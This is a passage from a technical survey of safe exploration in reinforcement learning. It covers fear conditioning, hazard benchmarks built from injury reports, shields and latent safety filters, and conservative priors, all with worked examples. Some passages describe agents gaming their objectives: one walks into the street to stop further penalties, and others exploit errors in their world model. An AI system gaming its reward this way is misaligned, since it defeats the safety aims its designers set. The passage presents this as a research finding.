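Lipton and colleagues' intrinsic fear method stored the states that led up to the agent's own accidents. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) instead gave the agent examples of danger in advance. They used Sidewalk, a simulated task where the agent must walk along a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the street ends the attempt but carries no penalty, so ordinary reinforcement learning gets no direct signal that the street is dangerous.

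The method works as follows:

1. The researchers record 38 short sequences in which the agent approaches the street and 38 in which it moves elsewhere. Each lasts three steps.
2. A neural network with a separate memory learns to tell the two kinds apart.
3. As the agent explores, the network compares its recent views with the stored sequences. If they match the dangerous ones closely enough, the agent receives a penalty.

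The network converts each sequence into a vector and measures the angle between the vectors. The similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The penalty applies only if the similarity reaches a threshold, which Sanchez and colleagues varied from 0.25 to 0.95.

Attempts were capped at 150 steps. Averaged over five runs, which varied considerably, agents without the penalty lasted 115 steps, those with a threshold of 0.25 lasted 129, those with 0.60 lasted 135, and those with 0.95 lasted 108. All the agents earned almost no reward, with averages of 0.001 or less, while an earlier method that started from a known optimal policy earned about 0.77. Since the agents hardly ever reached the goal, most attempts that ended early must have ended in the street, so the warnings may have delayed the accident but didn't prevent it.

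A version that stored single images did worse still, lasting 61 steps on average. Its penalty applied almost all the time, so the agent received less total penalty if it ended the attempt quickly, and it learned to do this by walking into the street. Penalizing situations that resemble danger can therefore encourage the accident the penalty is meant to prevent, if the accident stops further penalties.

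Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that a low threshold makes the agent avoid anything that looks like the stored examples, even when it is harmless. They compare this to generalised anxiety in people. With a high threshold, the agent ignores danger that looks slightly different from the examples. The researchers advise against using the method in critical infrastructure, since a badly chosen threshold could lead to unexpected risks.

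The information about the street comes from the researchers, who knew where it was and moved the agent towards it. They could stop a real robot before it reached the edge, because the stored sequences only have to show the approach. But the robot would still have to judge which other places are dangerous for the same reason. A stored view of the ledge might match a harmless balcony with a similar railing but not an unguarded loading platform.

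### Injury reports and language models

People have described far more accidents than any robot could safely experience. Language models trained on these descriptions can learn about hazards that no robot has encountered. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this knowledge. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, which draws on reports from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals.

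The researchers took 338,265 cases from 2023 and had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro turn them into questions. For each question, the model described how the situation might have looked to the injured person or someone nearby, and listed actions that would make the injury more or less likely. The procedure favoured questions close to the point where the right answer changes, because obvious questions would reveal little. The researchers also adjusted the mix of questions to reflect how common each injury is in the hospital statistics.

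*Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its robot models, measured how often models agreed with humans about what was safe or unsafe. The general model Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as the robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER, which had received extra training on such questions, and the report describes both as having a strong understanding of physical safety. The similar results suggest that the general model already had much of the relevant knowledge.

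*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes a newer version, ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos generated by Google's Veo 3 and tasks that test whether a model can follow physical constraints. Its injury scenarios still come from hospital reports. The videos can test whether a model recognises a dangerous situation, but they are weaker evidence about physics, since a later version of Veo produced an impossible car collision in a test described earlier. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether models that process images and text can detect unsafe actions in the home.

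Naming a hazard is easier than predicting which action will trigger it. A language model can easily identify the danger of a robot driving along an open ledge above people. It's much harder to predict whether turning the wheels by five degrees, at a particular speed and with a particular load, will send the robot over the edge. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) notes that ASIMOV-2.0 includes questions about the risks in a situation, their severity, and the consequences of actions. But when a question describes an action in words, its writer has usually already picked out the relevant facts. A robot has to notice those facts itself and choose among motor commands.

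The robots' safety design reflects this difference. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the model reasons about safety before acting, while separate low-level systems handle problems such as avoiding collisions. A language model's warning could help the delivery robot the way a caretaker's label on the ledge does.

Injury reports also give little information about how likely an accident is, because hospitals don't record the times when nothing happened. Suppose people climb ladders 10 million times and roofs 100,000 times, and hospitals report 1,000 injuries from ladders and 100 from roofs. The risk per climb is one in 1,000 for roofs and one in 10,000 for ladders. The reports alone would show only that ladders caused more injuries. The delivery robot's log records only safe trips, so it lacks the accidents instead. Combining the two sources would give a rate only if they covered the same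 activity under similar conditions.

Most of these reports also describe injuries to people during their own activities. Records of accidents with robots are much rarer. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) cites an official count of 61 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2015, and a Finnish study that found international data scarce. Surgical robots are better documented. American regulators received reports of 1,391 patient injuries and 144 deaths from 2000 to 2013, during more than 1.75 million procedures. That is about one reported injury per 1,260 procedures, though a report doesn't establish that the robot caused the injury. A new kind of robot may have no accident reports at all.

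## Shields that block dangerous actions

Designers can learn from injury reports that robots fall off ledges, but they still have to keep their own robot off the ledge while it learns and tries odd actions. They can add a *shield*, which control engineers call a safety filter, to check each proposed action and replace those it classifies as unsafe. The Blockers described earlier do a similar job by imitating a person's decisions. A shield can instead use a model of the world to calculate whether the agent could still avoid the danger after taking an action.

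### Working backwards from a pit

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield before the agent starts learning. The designers provide a rule the agent must never break, along with an *abstraction*, a simplified model of the part of the world that matters for the rule. For each situation and action, the abstraction specifies everything that could happen next, without giving probabilities.

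Suppose a robot drives along a corridor of five cells, and the fifth is a pit. At each step it can drive, which takes it one cell forward, or brake. The brakes work one step late, so a moving robot rolls one more cell before it stops. If the robot is standing still, braking keeps it where it is. It cannot reverse. The rule is that it must never enter cell 5, and the computation works backwards from there:

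1. Mark the pit as unsafe.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state. A robot moving in cell 4 ends up in the pit whether it drives or brakes, so this state gets a mark.
3. Repeat until there is nothing new to mark. A robot moving in cell 3 can still brake and stop in cell 4, so the computation ends here.

The unmarked states are those from which the robot can always follow the rule. They form the *winning region*, a name that comes from treating the problem as a game against the environment. The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in this region.

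| Cell | Allowed if standing still | Allowed if moving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive or brake | Drive or brake |
| 2 | Drive or brake | Drive or brake |
| 3 | Brake | Brake |
| 4 | Brake | Nothing is safe |

A simpler check that blocked only the actions leading straight into the pit would let the robot drive from cell 3 to cell 4, and by then it could not stop.

Alshiekh and colleagues apply the method to a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never run dry or overflow. The valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. An open valve can let in 2 litres per second while nothing flows out, so opening it may add 6 litres before it can close again. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Within these limits, the agent can learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level and use that to save energy. The shield works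 without this information.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent propose an action and replace it if it is unsafe. A shield that replaces actions has to stay in place after training, as a Blocker does, because an agent that gets the replacement's reward for an unsafe proposal can learn to rate that proposal as highly as a safe one.

### What the guarantee depends on

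If the abstraction is right, the agent never breaks the rule, during or after training, whatever its learning algorithm does. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For any action it blocks, they construct a world that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which the action has some chance of leading to a violation.

Suppose the corridor floor is wet, and a braking robot rolls two cells instead of one. The shield lets the robot drive into cell 3, then makes it brake, and the robot slides into the pit. The guarantee doesn't cover this, because the abstraction excludes a two-cell roll. The shield computation counts any event the abstraction excludes as a win for the agent, since the shield only has to work in worlds that fit the abstraction.

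If the engineers had allowed for a roll of either one or two cells, the shield would have kept the robot from driving into cell 3 at all. If they had allowed for a slide of any length, the robot could never have set off. If they had left out the pit, the shield would have permitted every action. A formal shield prevents only the accidents that its designers' rule and abstraction cover, and a broader abstraction leaves the agent less freedom.

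### Shields in a learned world model

Designers rarely have a suitable abstraction for an agent that works from images. An earlier method for Atari games instead used a simulator to look five steps ahead, which reduced some kinds of rule violation, but few real tasks come with an exact simulator. *Latent shielding* replaces the simulator with a learned world model and checks imagined trajectories for states that it classifies as unsafe.

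Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, extend latent shielding to look further ahead. Experts specify which game states break the rules, and the world model learns to predict a cost for those states. Before each real action, the method works as follows:

1. The world model imagines 512 trajectories of 15 steps each, in which the agent follows its current policy.
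2. Two safety critics estimate the cost of what might happen after the last imagined step. This extends the check to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play.
3. The shield calculates the share of trajectories without a predicted violation.
4. If the share is at least 99 percent, the agent carries out its action. Otherwise a *backup policy*, which has learned in the world model to minimise cost, chooses the action.

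With 512 trajectories, six predicted violations are therefore enough to trigger the backup policy. The strict threshold allows for sampling error, because Goodall and Belardinelli actually tolerate a 10 percent chance of a violation within the 30 steps. To estimate the probability of a violation to within e, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, the number of trajectories m must satisfy

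m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2e²)

For an error of 0.09 and a δ of 0.05, 228 trajectories are enough. Preventing a catastrophe requires much stricter limits. To show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below one in a million, the shield would need about three million imagined trajectories with no violations. Even then, the result would apply only to the world model. The formula assumes that the trajectories come from the true dynamics, and Goodall and Belardinelli leave the effect of the model's errors to future work.

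They trained agents with and without the shield for 40 million frames on two games. In Assault, the agent must not get hit or overheat its weapon. In Seaquest, it steers a submarine that must not get hit, run out of oxygen or surface at the wrong time.

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
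| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

The shield reduced violations by 27 percent in Assault and 69 percent in Seaquest. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that these results are preliminary, because they trained each agent only once and for less time than usual.

Thousands of violations remained, and the shield needed some of them because its world model learns to predict a cost from recorded states that broke the rules. Until the agent has broken a rule, the model has no examples to learn from. This is acceptable in a video game, but for the delivery robot each example would be a fall. Researchers are still developing shields based on learned models, for example in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

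### Latent safety filters

Some failures, such as sweets spilling from a bag, are easy to recognise but hard to describe in equations, which would have to capture how the bag, the sweets and a robot's gripper affect one another. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) developed *latent safety filters* for such cases in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. "Latent" refers to the world model's internal state, written z.

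The filter starts with a failure classifier ℓ(z), trained on images that people have labelled as safe or failed. Its score is positive for safe states and negative for failures. The filter then has to find the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but failure is already unavoidable. For this it learns a *safety value* V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

where z′ is the next state that the world model predicts, and the maximum is over the robot's possible actions. V(z) is therefore the lowest score the robot will reach from z onwards if it acts as safely as possible. If V(z) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

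Suppose the classifier scores the pit in the five-cell corridor as −1 and every other cell as 1. A robot moving in cell 4 has a current score of 1, but both of its actions lead to the pit, so V is −1. A robot moving in cell 3 can brake safely, so V is 1. The equation identifies the same doomed state as the backwards computation did.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so later successes can make up for an earlier failure. Scores of 1, 1, −1, 1 and 1 add up to 3, but their minimum is −1. If we take the minimum instead, nothing the robot does after a spill can cancel it out.

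A neural network learns V from imagined trajectories, along with a backup policy that picks the action with the highest value. To make the learning converge, Nakamura and colleagues use a version of the equation that gives less weight to distant failures. While the robot is working, the world model predicts the state that would follow each proposed action. If V for that state is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. In theory the threshold could be 0, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in a simulated task and 0.3 on a real robot to allow for errors and delays.

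When the world model treats outcomes as partly random, the equation uses the average of V over the possible next states, which can hide a rare catastrophe. If an action leads to a state worth −1 one time in a hundred and to a state worth 1 otherwise, the average is 0.98, well above either threshold. Nakamura and colleagues mention that designers could instead use the worst of several sampled outcomes, but ten samples would still miss a one-in-a-hundred outcome about 90 percent of the time.

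### Tests with a car, blocks and a bag of Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The filter's backup policy, which used images, avoided a crash in 240 of 250 trials that started from positions where a crash was avoidable. A comparable policy that knew the car's exact position avoided a crash in 246.

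They then retrained the world model on data without right turns. The new filter classified positions as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. Leaving escapes out of the training data can thus make a filter too cautious, while leaving out accidents can make it too permissive.

The next task, also simulated, was to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one sequence of 28 steps, the failure classifier detected the failure only at the end, when the red blocks had fallen. The safety value turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Across 50 trials, blocks fell in 36 percent without the filter and 20 percent with it. With the filter, the robot completed the task in every trial where no block fell. A safety critic like the one Srinivasan and colleagues used was harder to tune. With one threshold, blocks fell in 28 percent of trials and the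 robot left 4 percent unfinished. A stricter threshold reduced falls to 22 percent of trials, but the robot left 70 percent unfinished.

Nakamura and colleagues gave a real robot arm the task of picking up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag safely in 150, and spilled Skittles in the remaining 150. People labelled the visible failures.

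To test the filter on a policy that often failed, the researchers trained one on demonstrations in which a person sealed the bag's opening so that nothing could fall out, then lifted the bag by its closed end. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in 4, and three of those spills were a single Skittle each. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained policy, which dropped one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

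The filter also prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour or the table was covered with a black cloth. But it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags were stiffer. With one kind, it started to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder captured the similarity between the bags, but the world model could not predict how the stiffer ones would move.

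Nakamura and colleagues state that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, and that the model therefore needs some unsafe data. Deliberately spilling sweets 150 times does almost no harm, but nobody could collect 150 falls from the ledge in the same way.

### Dangers the sensors do not show

A world model can also miss a danger that is in its training data if the sensors do not reveal it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with two cooking tasks.

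In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. With a filter that used both an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With a filter that used only the ordinary camera, it failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20, even though that filter's training recordings were correctly labeled for overheating.

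An accuracy score could have hidden this problem. A simple classifier using the ordinary camera's images was 87 percent accurate at telling whether the wax was too hot, mainly because the wax was usually at a safe temperature. Kim and colleagues instead estimated how much of the uncertainty about overheating each camera removed. The ordinary camera removed about 22 percent and the infrared one about 80 percent.

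They found a partial remedy that needs the infrared camera only during training, when the world model receives ordinary images but must also predict the infrared ones. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still couldn't detect how hot the wax was.

In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. Kim and colleagues recorded 50 spills and checked what the world model had predicted just before each one. With only the camera, the model predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill in more than half of the cases. With a touch sensor on the gripper as well, it made this mistake once.

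They then used the 50 spills to recalibrate the shield. For each world model, they set the threshold so that the shield would let through about 12 percent of the movements that cause a spill. The camera-only shield had to block any movement with a predicted risk above 2 percent, while the shield with touch could allow movements with a predicted risk of up to 24 percent. In new trials, each shield let the arm spill rice from a full bottle 7 times out of 50. But when the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-only shield allowed pouring in 18 percent of trials, while the shield with touch allowed it in 60 percent.

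Calibration can therefore make up for a missing sensor, but it then blocks many safe actions. Calibration also needs recorded failures. To limit missed spills to one in a thousand with this method, Kim and colleagues would have needed at least 999 recorded spills.

### Choosing the failure while the robot is working

The Skittles filter only prevents spills. To also keep the robot away from a laptop, someone would have to label new failures and train a new filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure with a picture while the robot is in use.

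AnySafe replaces the failure classifier with a similarity measure. It converts the user's picture of a failure and the robot's current state into vectors, and the closer their directions are, the closer the robot is to failure. During training, the filter picks random images from the world model's data, treats each as a failure, and learns to avoid it. Labelled examples then determine how similar a state must be to the picture to count as a failure. Designers can adjust this threshold without retraining the filter.

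Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe on a robot arm that swept chocolates across a table. The user marked the forbidden area with a picture of chocolates in it. Across 30 recorded sweeps towards such areas, the chocolates came too close less than 2 percent of the time. The researchers also trained three ordinary filters, each for a different area. When they chose a new area between two of these, AnySafe detected the danger but none of the three filters did. In a simulated driving task, AnySafe avoided a collision from 92 percent of the starting positions, compared with 91 percent for a filter trained for a single obstacle.

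The failure picture can show a harmless scene, such as an area of the table that is forbidden even though no recording shows an accident there. A caretaker could likewise show the delivery robot a picture taken at the start of the ledge, provided the world model's training data included that view. AnySafe works only with images like those the world model has seen, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. If the caretaker showed it a picture of a fall, the filter couldn't reliably tell which actions lead to one.

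### A shield that learns from its own mistakes

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) starts with an empty shield because designers cannot foresee every hazard. Whenever an agent makes a catastrophic mistake, the shield adds the state and the action to a table, and no agent that uses the table can take that action in that state again. Lipton and colleagues' intrinsic fear also keeps a permanent record of accidents, but uses it only to penalise dangerous states, not to block actions.

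Shperberg and colleagues tested the method on a grid where a few squares sometimes contain lava. The agent could not see the lava directly, and each arrangement counted as a separate kind of event, so the agent could not generalise from one mistake to another. With the shield, it learned the best route and never repeated a mistake. Every other method repeated at least one mistake within 200 attempts. Two versions of a very cautious method made fewer mistakes overall, but only because they learned to barely move. Ten agents sharing one table found the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables, and made fewer mistakes as a group.

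This could make a fleet of cars steadily safer, but each entry in the table requires an accident, so if there are 50 fatal mistakes to discover, the fleet has to make all 50. The table also works only if the same state can occur twice. A robot 2.31 metres from a wall and one 2.32 metres away would need separate entries. A neural network could generalise between them, but it might then let the agent repeat a mistake.

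The agent also needs to be told which action was the mistake. In the five-cell corridor, the robot falls after leaving cell 4, but its mistake was driving out of cell 3. If the table banned only the last action before the fall, the robot could return to cell 4 at speed and fall again. Shperberg and colleagues assume the agent receives this information, and suggest it could come from running a simulator backwards or from experts, as it does after aviation accidents.

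### When the planner and the shield share a world model

A shield with a hand-built abstraction is independent of the agent's planner, so it still blocks dangerous actions that the planner chooses by exploiting errors in a learned world model. This protection is weaker if the shield and planner use the same model. In the Atari experiments, the same world model trained the agent's policy and generated the trajectories used to check it. If a shared model wrongly predicted that the ledge was safe, all 512 imagined trips would arrive safely and the shield would let the delivery robot proceed.

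A caretaker can correct this by labelling the start of the ledge as a failure. As with the slow-braking puck, the world model then only has to predict how the robot brakes. If the robot slows down by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and half a metre from 1 metre per second. From that one label, the shield can work out where the robot must start braking at any speed and make it brake there on every trip, even when the planner predicts that the ledge is safe. The caretaker still has to know that the ledge is dangerous. If nobody knows about a hazard, designers can have the shield count unfamiliar states as failures.

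## Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

A robot that treats every unfamiliar situation as dangerous can avoid an accident that nobody has witnessed. The delivery robot would stay off the ledge because its log contains no trips there. This caution comes from an assumption, called a conservative prior, which researchers have built into agents in several ways. Some methods penalise the agent for going beyond the situations in its data, some assume a limit on how suddenly danger can appear, and some make the agent plan for the worst world it considers plausible. Any such method needs a reliable test of what is unfamiliar and must leave the robot enough freedom to do its job.

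### Penalties for leaving the data

Two papers from 2020 built caution into agents that learn only from a fixed log. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide all state-action pairs into known and unknown ones, and add an imaginary state called HALT to the world model:

next state = the model's prediction if (s, a) is known, and HALT if it is unknown

The agent can never leave HALT, where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. Suppose κ is 1 and each reward counts for 1 percent less than the one before. The total penalty for entering HALT is then about 100 units, so the delivery robot would not drive onto the ledge to save 1 unit of time, even though its model predicts no fall.

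In theory, a pair counts as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α. The error is the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its probability in the real world. Calculating it requires knowing the real probabilities, so Kidambi and colleagues instead train four neural networks and compare their predictions. If any two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the pair counts as unknown. They note that the model may be accurate for some of the pairs this test flags.

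They also prove that the cautious model cannot overestimate a policy by much. If the starting state is known, the overestimate is at most

2γRα / (1 − γ)²

where R is the size of the largest reward or penalty and γ is the discount, 0.99 in this example. With R = 1 and α at one in 10,000, the limit is about 2 units out of a possible 100. But if R is the 1,000,000-unit penalty for a fall, the limit is about 2,000,000 units. To bring it below the 1 unit that the ledge saves, α would have to be about one in 20 billion. The guarantee is useful for ordinary rewards, but it is far too loose to rule out a rare catastrophe in familiar territory.

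Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use a gentler penalty. They replace the reward r for each imagined step with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised total never exceeds what it would really earn on average. For the delivery robot, their general formula for λ gives 99 million. In practice, designers tune λ by trial, and they estimate u from the networks' own outputs.

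Suppose the robot needs four steps to cross the ledge, each with a penalty of 5. It would refuse to cross for 1 unit but would cross for 30. Yu and colleagues suggest this flexibility could be an advantage over MOReL, since the agent can take "a few risky actions" and then return to familiar ground. That is reasonable when a risky action might waste some time, but not when it might make the robot fall on somebody.

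Both papers tested their methods mainly on simulated robots that walk, hop or run, and measured reward rather than accidents. Kidambi and colleagues found that performance improved steadily with the HALT state. Without it, performance often collapsed after a few hundred rounds of training, as the agent learned to exploit the model's errors.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, presents both ideas as standard ways to learn from a log with a world model. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that ends the imagined trajectory with zero reward when it reaches an unknown pair. This discourages an agent from seeking unknown pairs only if it expects positive reward elsewhere. An agent facing a stream of penalties might prefer to end the trajectory, like the one in the Sidewalk task that walked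 into the street.

### Expanding outwards from a safe start

A penalty keeps the agent near its data but doesn't help it extend the data safely. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) addresses this with SafeOpt, an algorithm that starts from a few options already known to be safe and gradually adds others. One application was choosing settings for therapeutic spinal cord stimulation.

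SafeOpt assumes that the agent can measure a safety margin and that this margin changes by at most L per unit of distance. A new point x′ counts as safe if some point x that is already safe satisfies

l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here l(x) is the lowest plausible margin at x given the measurements so far, d is the distance between the points, and h is the lowest acceptable margin. The estimates come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an error range for every point.

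Suppose the delivery robot measures the floor's grip as 0.60, give or take 0.05, and needs at least 0.40. If grip changes by at most 0.1 per metre, the robot can safely move (0.55 − 0.40) / 0.1 = 1.5 metres. There it measures 0.52, give or take 0.02, so it can go another metre. With high probability it never enters an unsafe place, although it started with data on only one spot.

Now suppose the floor ends abruptly. The grip is 0.5 until the wheel reaches the edge, then drops to zero within a centimetre. The assumed limit of 0.1 per metre is then wrong, and the robot can drive off the edge while following the rule exactly. For the rule to hold, L would have to be at least 50 per metre. The robot could then move only 3 millimetres after its first measurement, because the rule would have to allow for a cliff anywhere.

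The robot would do much better if it measured its distance from the edge, which shrinks steadily as it approaches. But someone would have to know that edges matter and give it a sensor that can measure that distance. The method also needs a margin that the robot can measure without an accident, so the probability of a fall can't serve as the margin. The local generalization assumption behind the mentor theorems is similarly weak where danger changes abruptly.

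In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) extended the approach to agents that move around. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, also requires a safe route back from each new place the agent visits. It would not let a robot roll down a ramp that it couldn't climb back up, even if the floor at the bottom had excellent grip. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring maps of real terrain. The agent has to know beforehand where each action will take it, and the delivery robot on the ledge doesn't know this.

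### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent without assuming that danger appears gradually. The agent has a list of possible worlds and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most probable worlds in order until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then picks the policy whose worst expected reward across those worlds is highest.

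Suppose the delivery robot assigns probability 0.99 to a world where the ledge is secure and 0.01 to one where every trip there ends in a fall. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The corridor is worth 0.8 in both worlds, while the ledge is worth 0.9 in the first and 0 in the second. A robot that averages over both worlds values the ledge at 0.891 and takes it. A pessimistic robot with β = 0.95 considers only the first world and also takes the ledge. With β = 0.995, it considers both worlds, values the ledge at 0, and takes the corridor.

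The two-worlds argument now helps the designers. Safe trips along the corridor never change the odds between the two worlds, so the robot never stops considering the one with the fall. Cohen and Hutter use this idea to prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause an event that has never happened before. For any such event, some possible world matches the true one until the event occurs and gives no reward afterwards. If that world starts with enough probability, the agent will always take it into account. The designers don't have to know which event to worry about, though guarding against a more complicated event may require a higher β.

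An agent this cautious would learn almost nothing by itself, so it can hand control to a mentor. Roughly, it picks a world at random from its beliefs and hands over control if the mentor would earn more in that world than the agent's worst-case estimate of its own earnings. Like Mentee, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and stops handing over control. If the caretaker drives along the ledge without falling, the robot can rule out the world where every trip ends in a fall. But the caretaker may also fall, if that world is the real one.

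In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to single actions, so that a shield could use it. They look for an upper limit on the probability of harm in the true world, even though nobody knows which world is the true one.

Suppose the true world is on the list and starts with probability w. Unlucky evidence can reduce its probability, but the chance that it ever falls below δw is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

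P(harm in the true world) ≤ the highest P(harm) in any world with a current probability of at least δw

If w is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the shield must consider every world with a probability of at least 0.0005 and block the action if any of them predicts too much harm. For catastrophes, a 5 percent chance that the limit fails is too high. With δ at one in a million, the shield would have to consider worlds with probabilities down to one in 100 million. Some of those could be far-fetched, and the shield might block nearly every action because of them.

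Both results require the true world to have some prior weight. If every world on the robot's list has a secure ledge, the worst of them has one too. The designers also have to guess how small the true world's weight w might be, since they don't know which world is true. Bengio and colleagues' limit requires a definition of harm, but Cohen and Hutter's result about new events does not.

Nobody can consider every possible world for a robot with a camera, so practical systems rely on disagreement among a few neural networks, which represent a much narrower range of worlds.

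### A car that jumps out of danger

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests this kind of caution in a shield called UNISafe. UNISafe builds on the latent safety filters described earlier, which use a world model to work out whether a robot can still avoid failure.

The first example is a simulated car that must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The world model's training data included no examples of the car entering the rectangle. When the model simulated the car driving in, the car suddenly reappeared in a safe place. A filter trained on such trajectories would learn that driving into the rectangle is harmless.

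A check for unfamiliar predicted states can miss this error, because the car lands in a familiar place. Seo and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty about the step itself, given the current state and action. They train five or ten small networks, depending on the task, to predict the world model's next internal state. Each network outputs a bell curve, whose width represents randomness in what happens next. The uncertainty is

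u = H(average of the curves) − average of H(each curve)

where H is a type of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Subtracting the second term removes the randomness that the networks agree on and leaves mainly the epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two networks predict positions 20 centimetres apart. If each curve has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, u is about 0.69, the maximum for two such networks. If each has a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, u is only 0.02, because the curves are wide and overlap almost completely. A measure that compared only the centres of the curves would give the same value in both cases.

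UNISafe then enlarges the set of failures. If ℓ(z) is the failure classifier's score for the internal state z, the new score is

ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive scaling factor. The score is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u is above ε. The filter uses this score in its safety value equation, so it also avoids states from which the robot could no longer stay in familiar territory. If the ledge counted as unfamiliar, the delivery robot would brake before reaching it, just as it would if a caretaker had labelled the ledge as a failure.

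### Setting the threshold without examples of danger

The method depends heavily on ε. To choose it, Seo and colleagues hold back some recordings from training and calculate u for each step. In the car experiments, they find, for each recording, the value that u exceeds in at most 5 percent of steps. They then set ε so that about 95 percent of these values are no higher than ε.

This procedure, called conformal prediction, guarantees at least a 95 percent chance that at least 95 percent of the steps in a new recording from the same source will count as familiar. The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't limit how many dangerous or unfamiliar steps the filter will accept, because the calibration used no examples of them.

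The researchers could check this in a simulated driving task where they knew the correct answer. The car failed if it went too far to either side, and none of the 1,000 training recordings showed this. The filter classified 93 percent of safe states and 95 percent of unsafe ones correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 0.94. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, it classified 98 percent of safe states correctly but only 43 percent of unsafe ones, so a test on safe recordings alone would have shown an improvement.

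The choice of uncertainty measure mattered too. A method that checked only whether the predicted state looked unfamiliar detected 56 percent of unsafe states. One that used the highest level of randomness predicted by any network detected 88 percent, but also rejected more safe states than UNISafe. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that MOPO used this second measure in practice, so MOPO's penalty may partly have measured randomness instead of lack of knowledge.

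These results are encouraging because the filter detected a danger that was absent from its data. But the task suited the filter, since the unfamiliar region and the dangerous region were nearly the same.

In another test, the car had to avoid a circle in the middle of a square. The training data included 1,000 careful drives and up to 1,000 random ones, some of which hit the circle. With no random drives, a filter based only on recorded failures had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, while UNISafe reached 0.84. With 50 random drives the figures were 0.84 and 0.93, and with 500 both filters reached 0.97. Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous helped most when the data contained few or no failures, as would be the case for a catastrophe.

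### Blocks and a tower

Seo and colleagues then gave a simulated robot arm a harder task, pulling the middle block from a stack of three and leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. They compared several filters over 1,000 random starting positions. In the table, "unfinished" means the robot ran out of time without failing.

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
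| Trained on successes only, with unfamiliar states as failures | 28% | 1% | 71% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar states (UNISafe) | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| The same, with a broader uncertainty measure | 18% | 28% | 54% |

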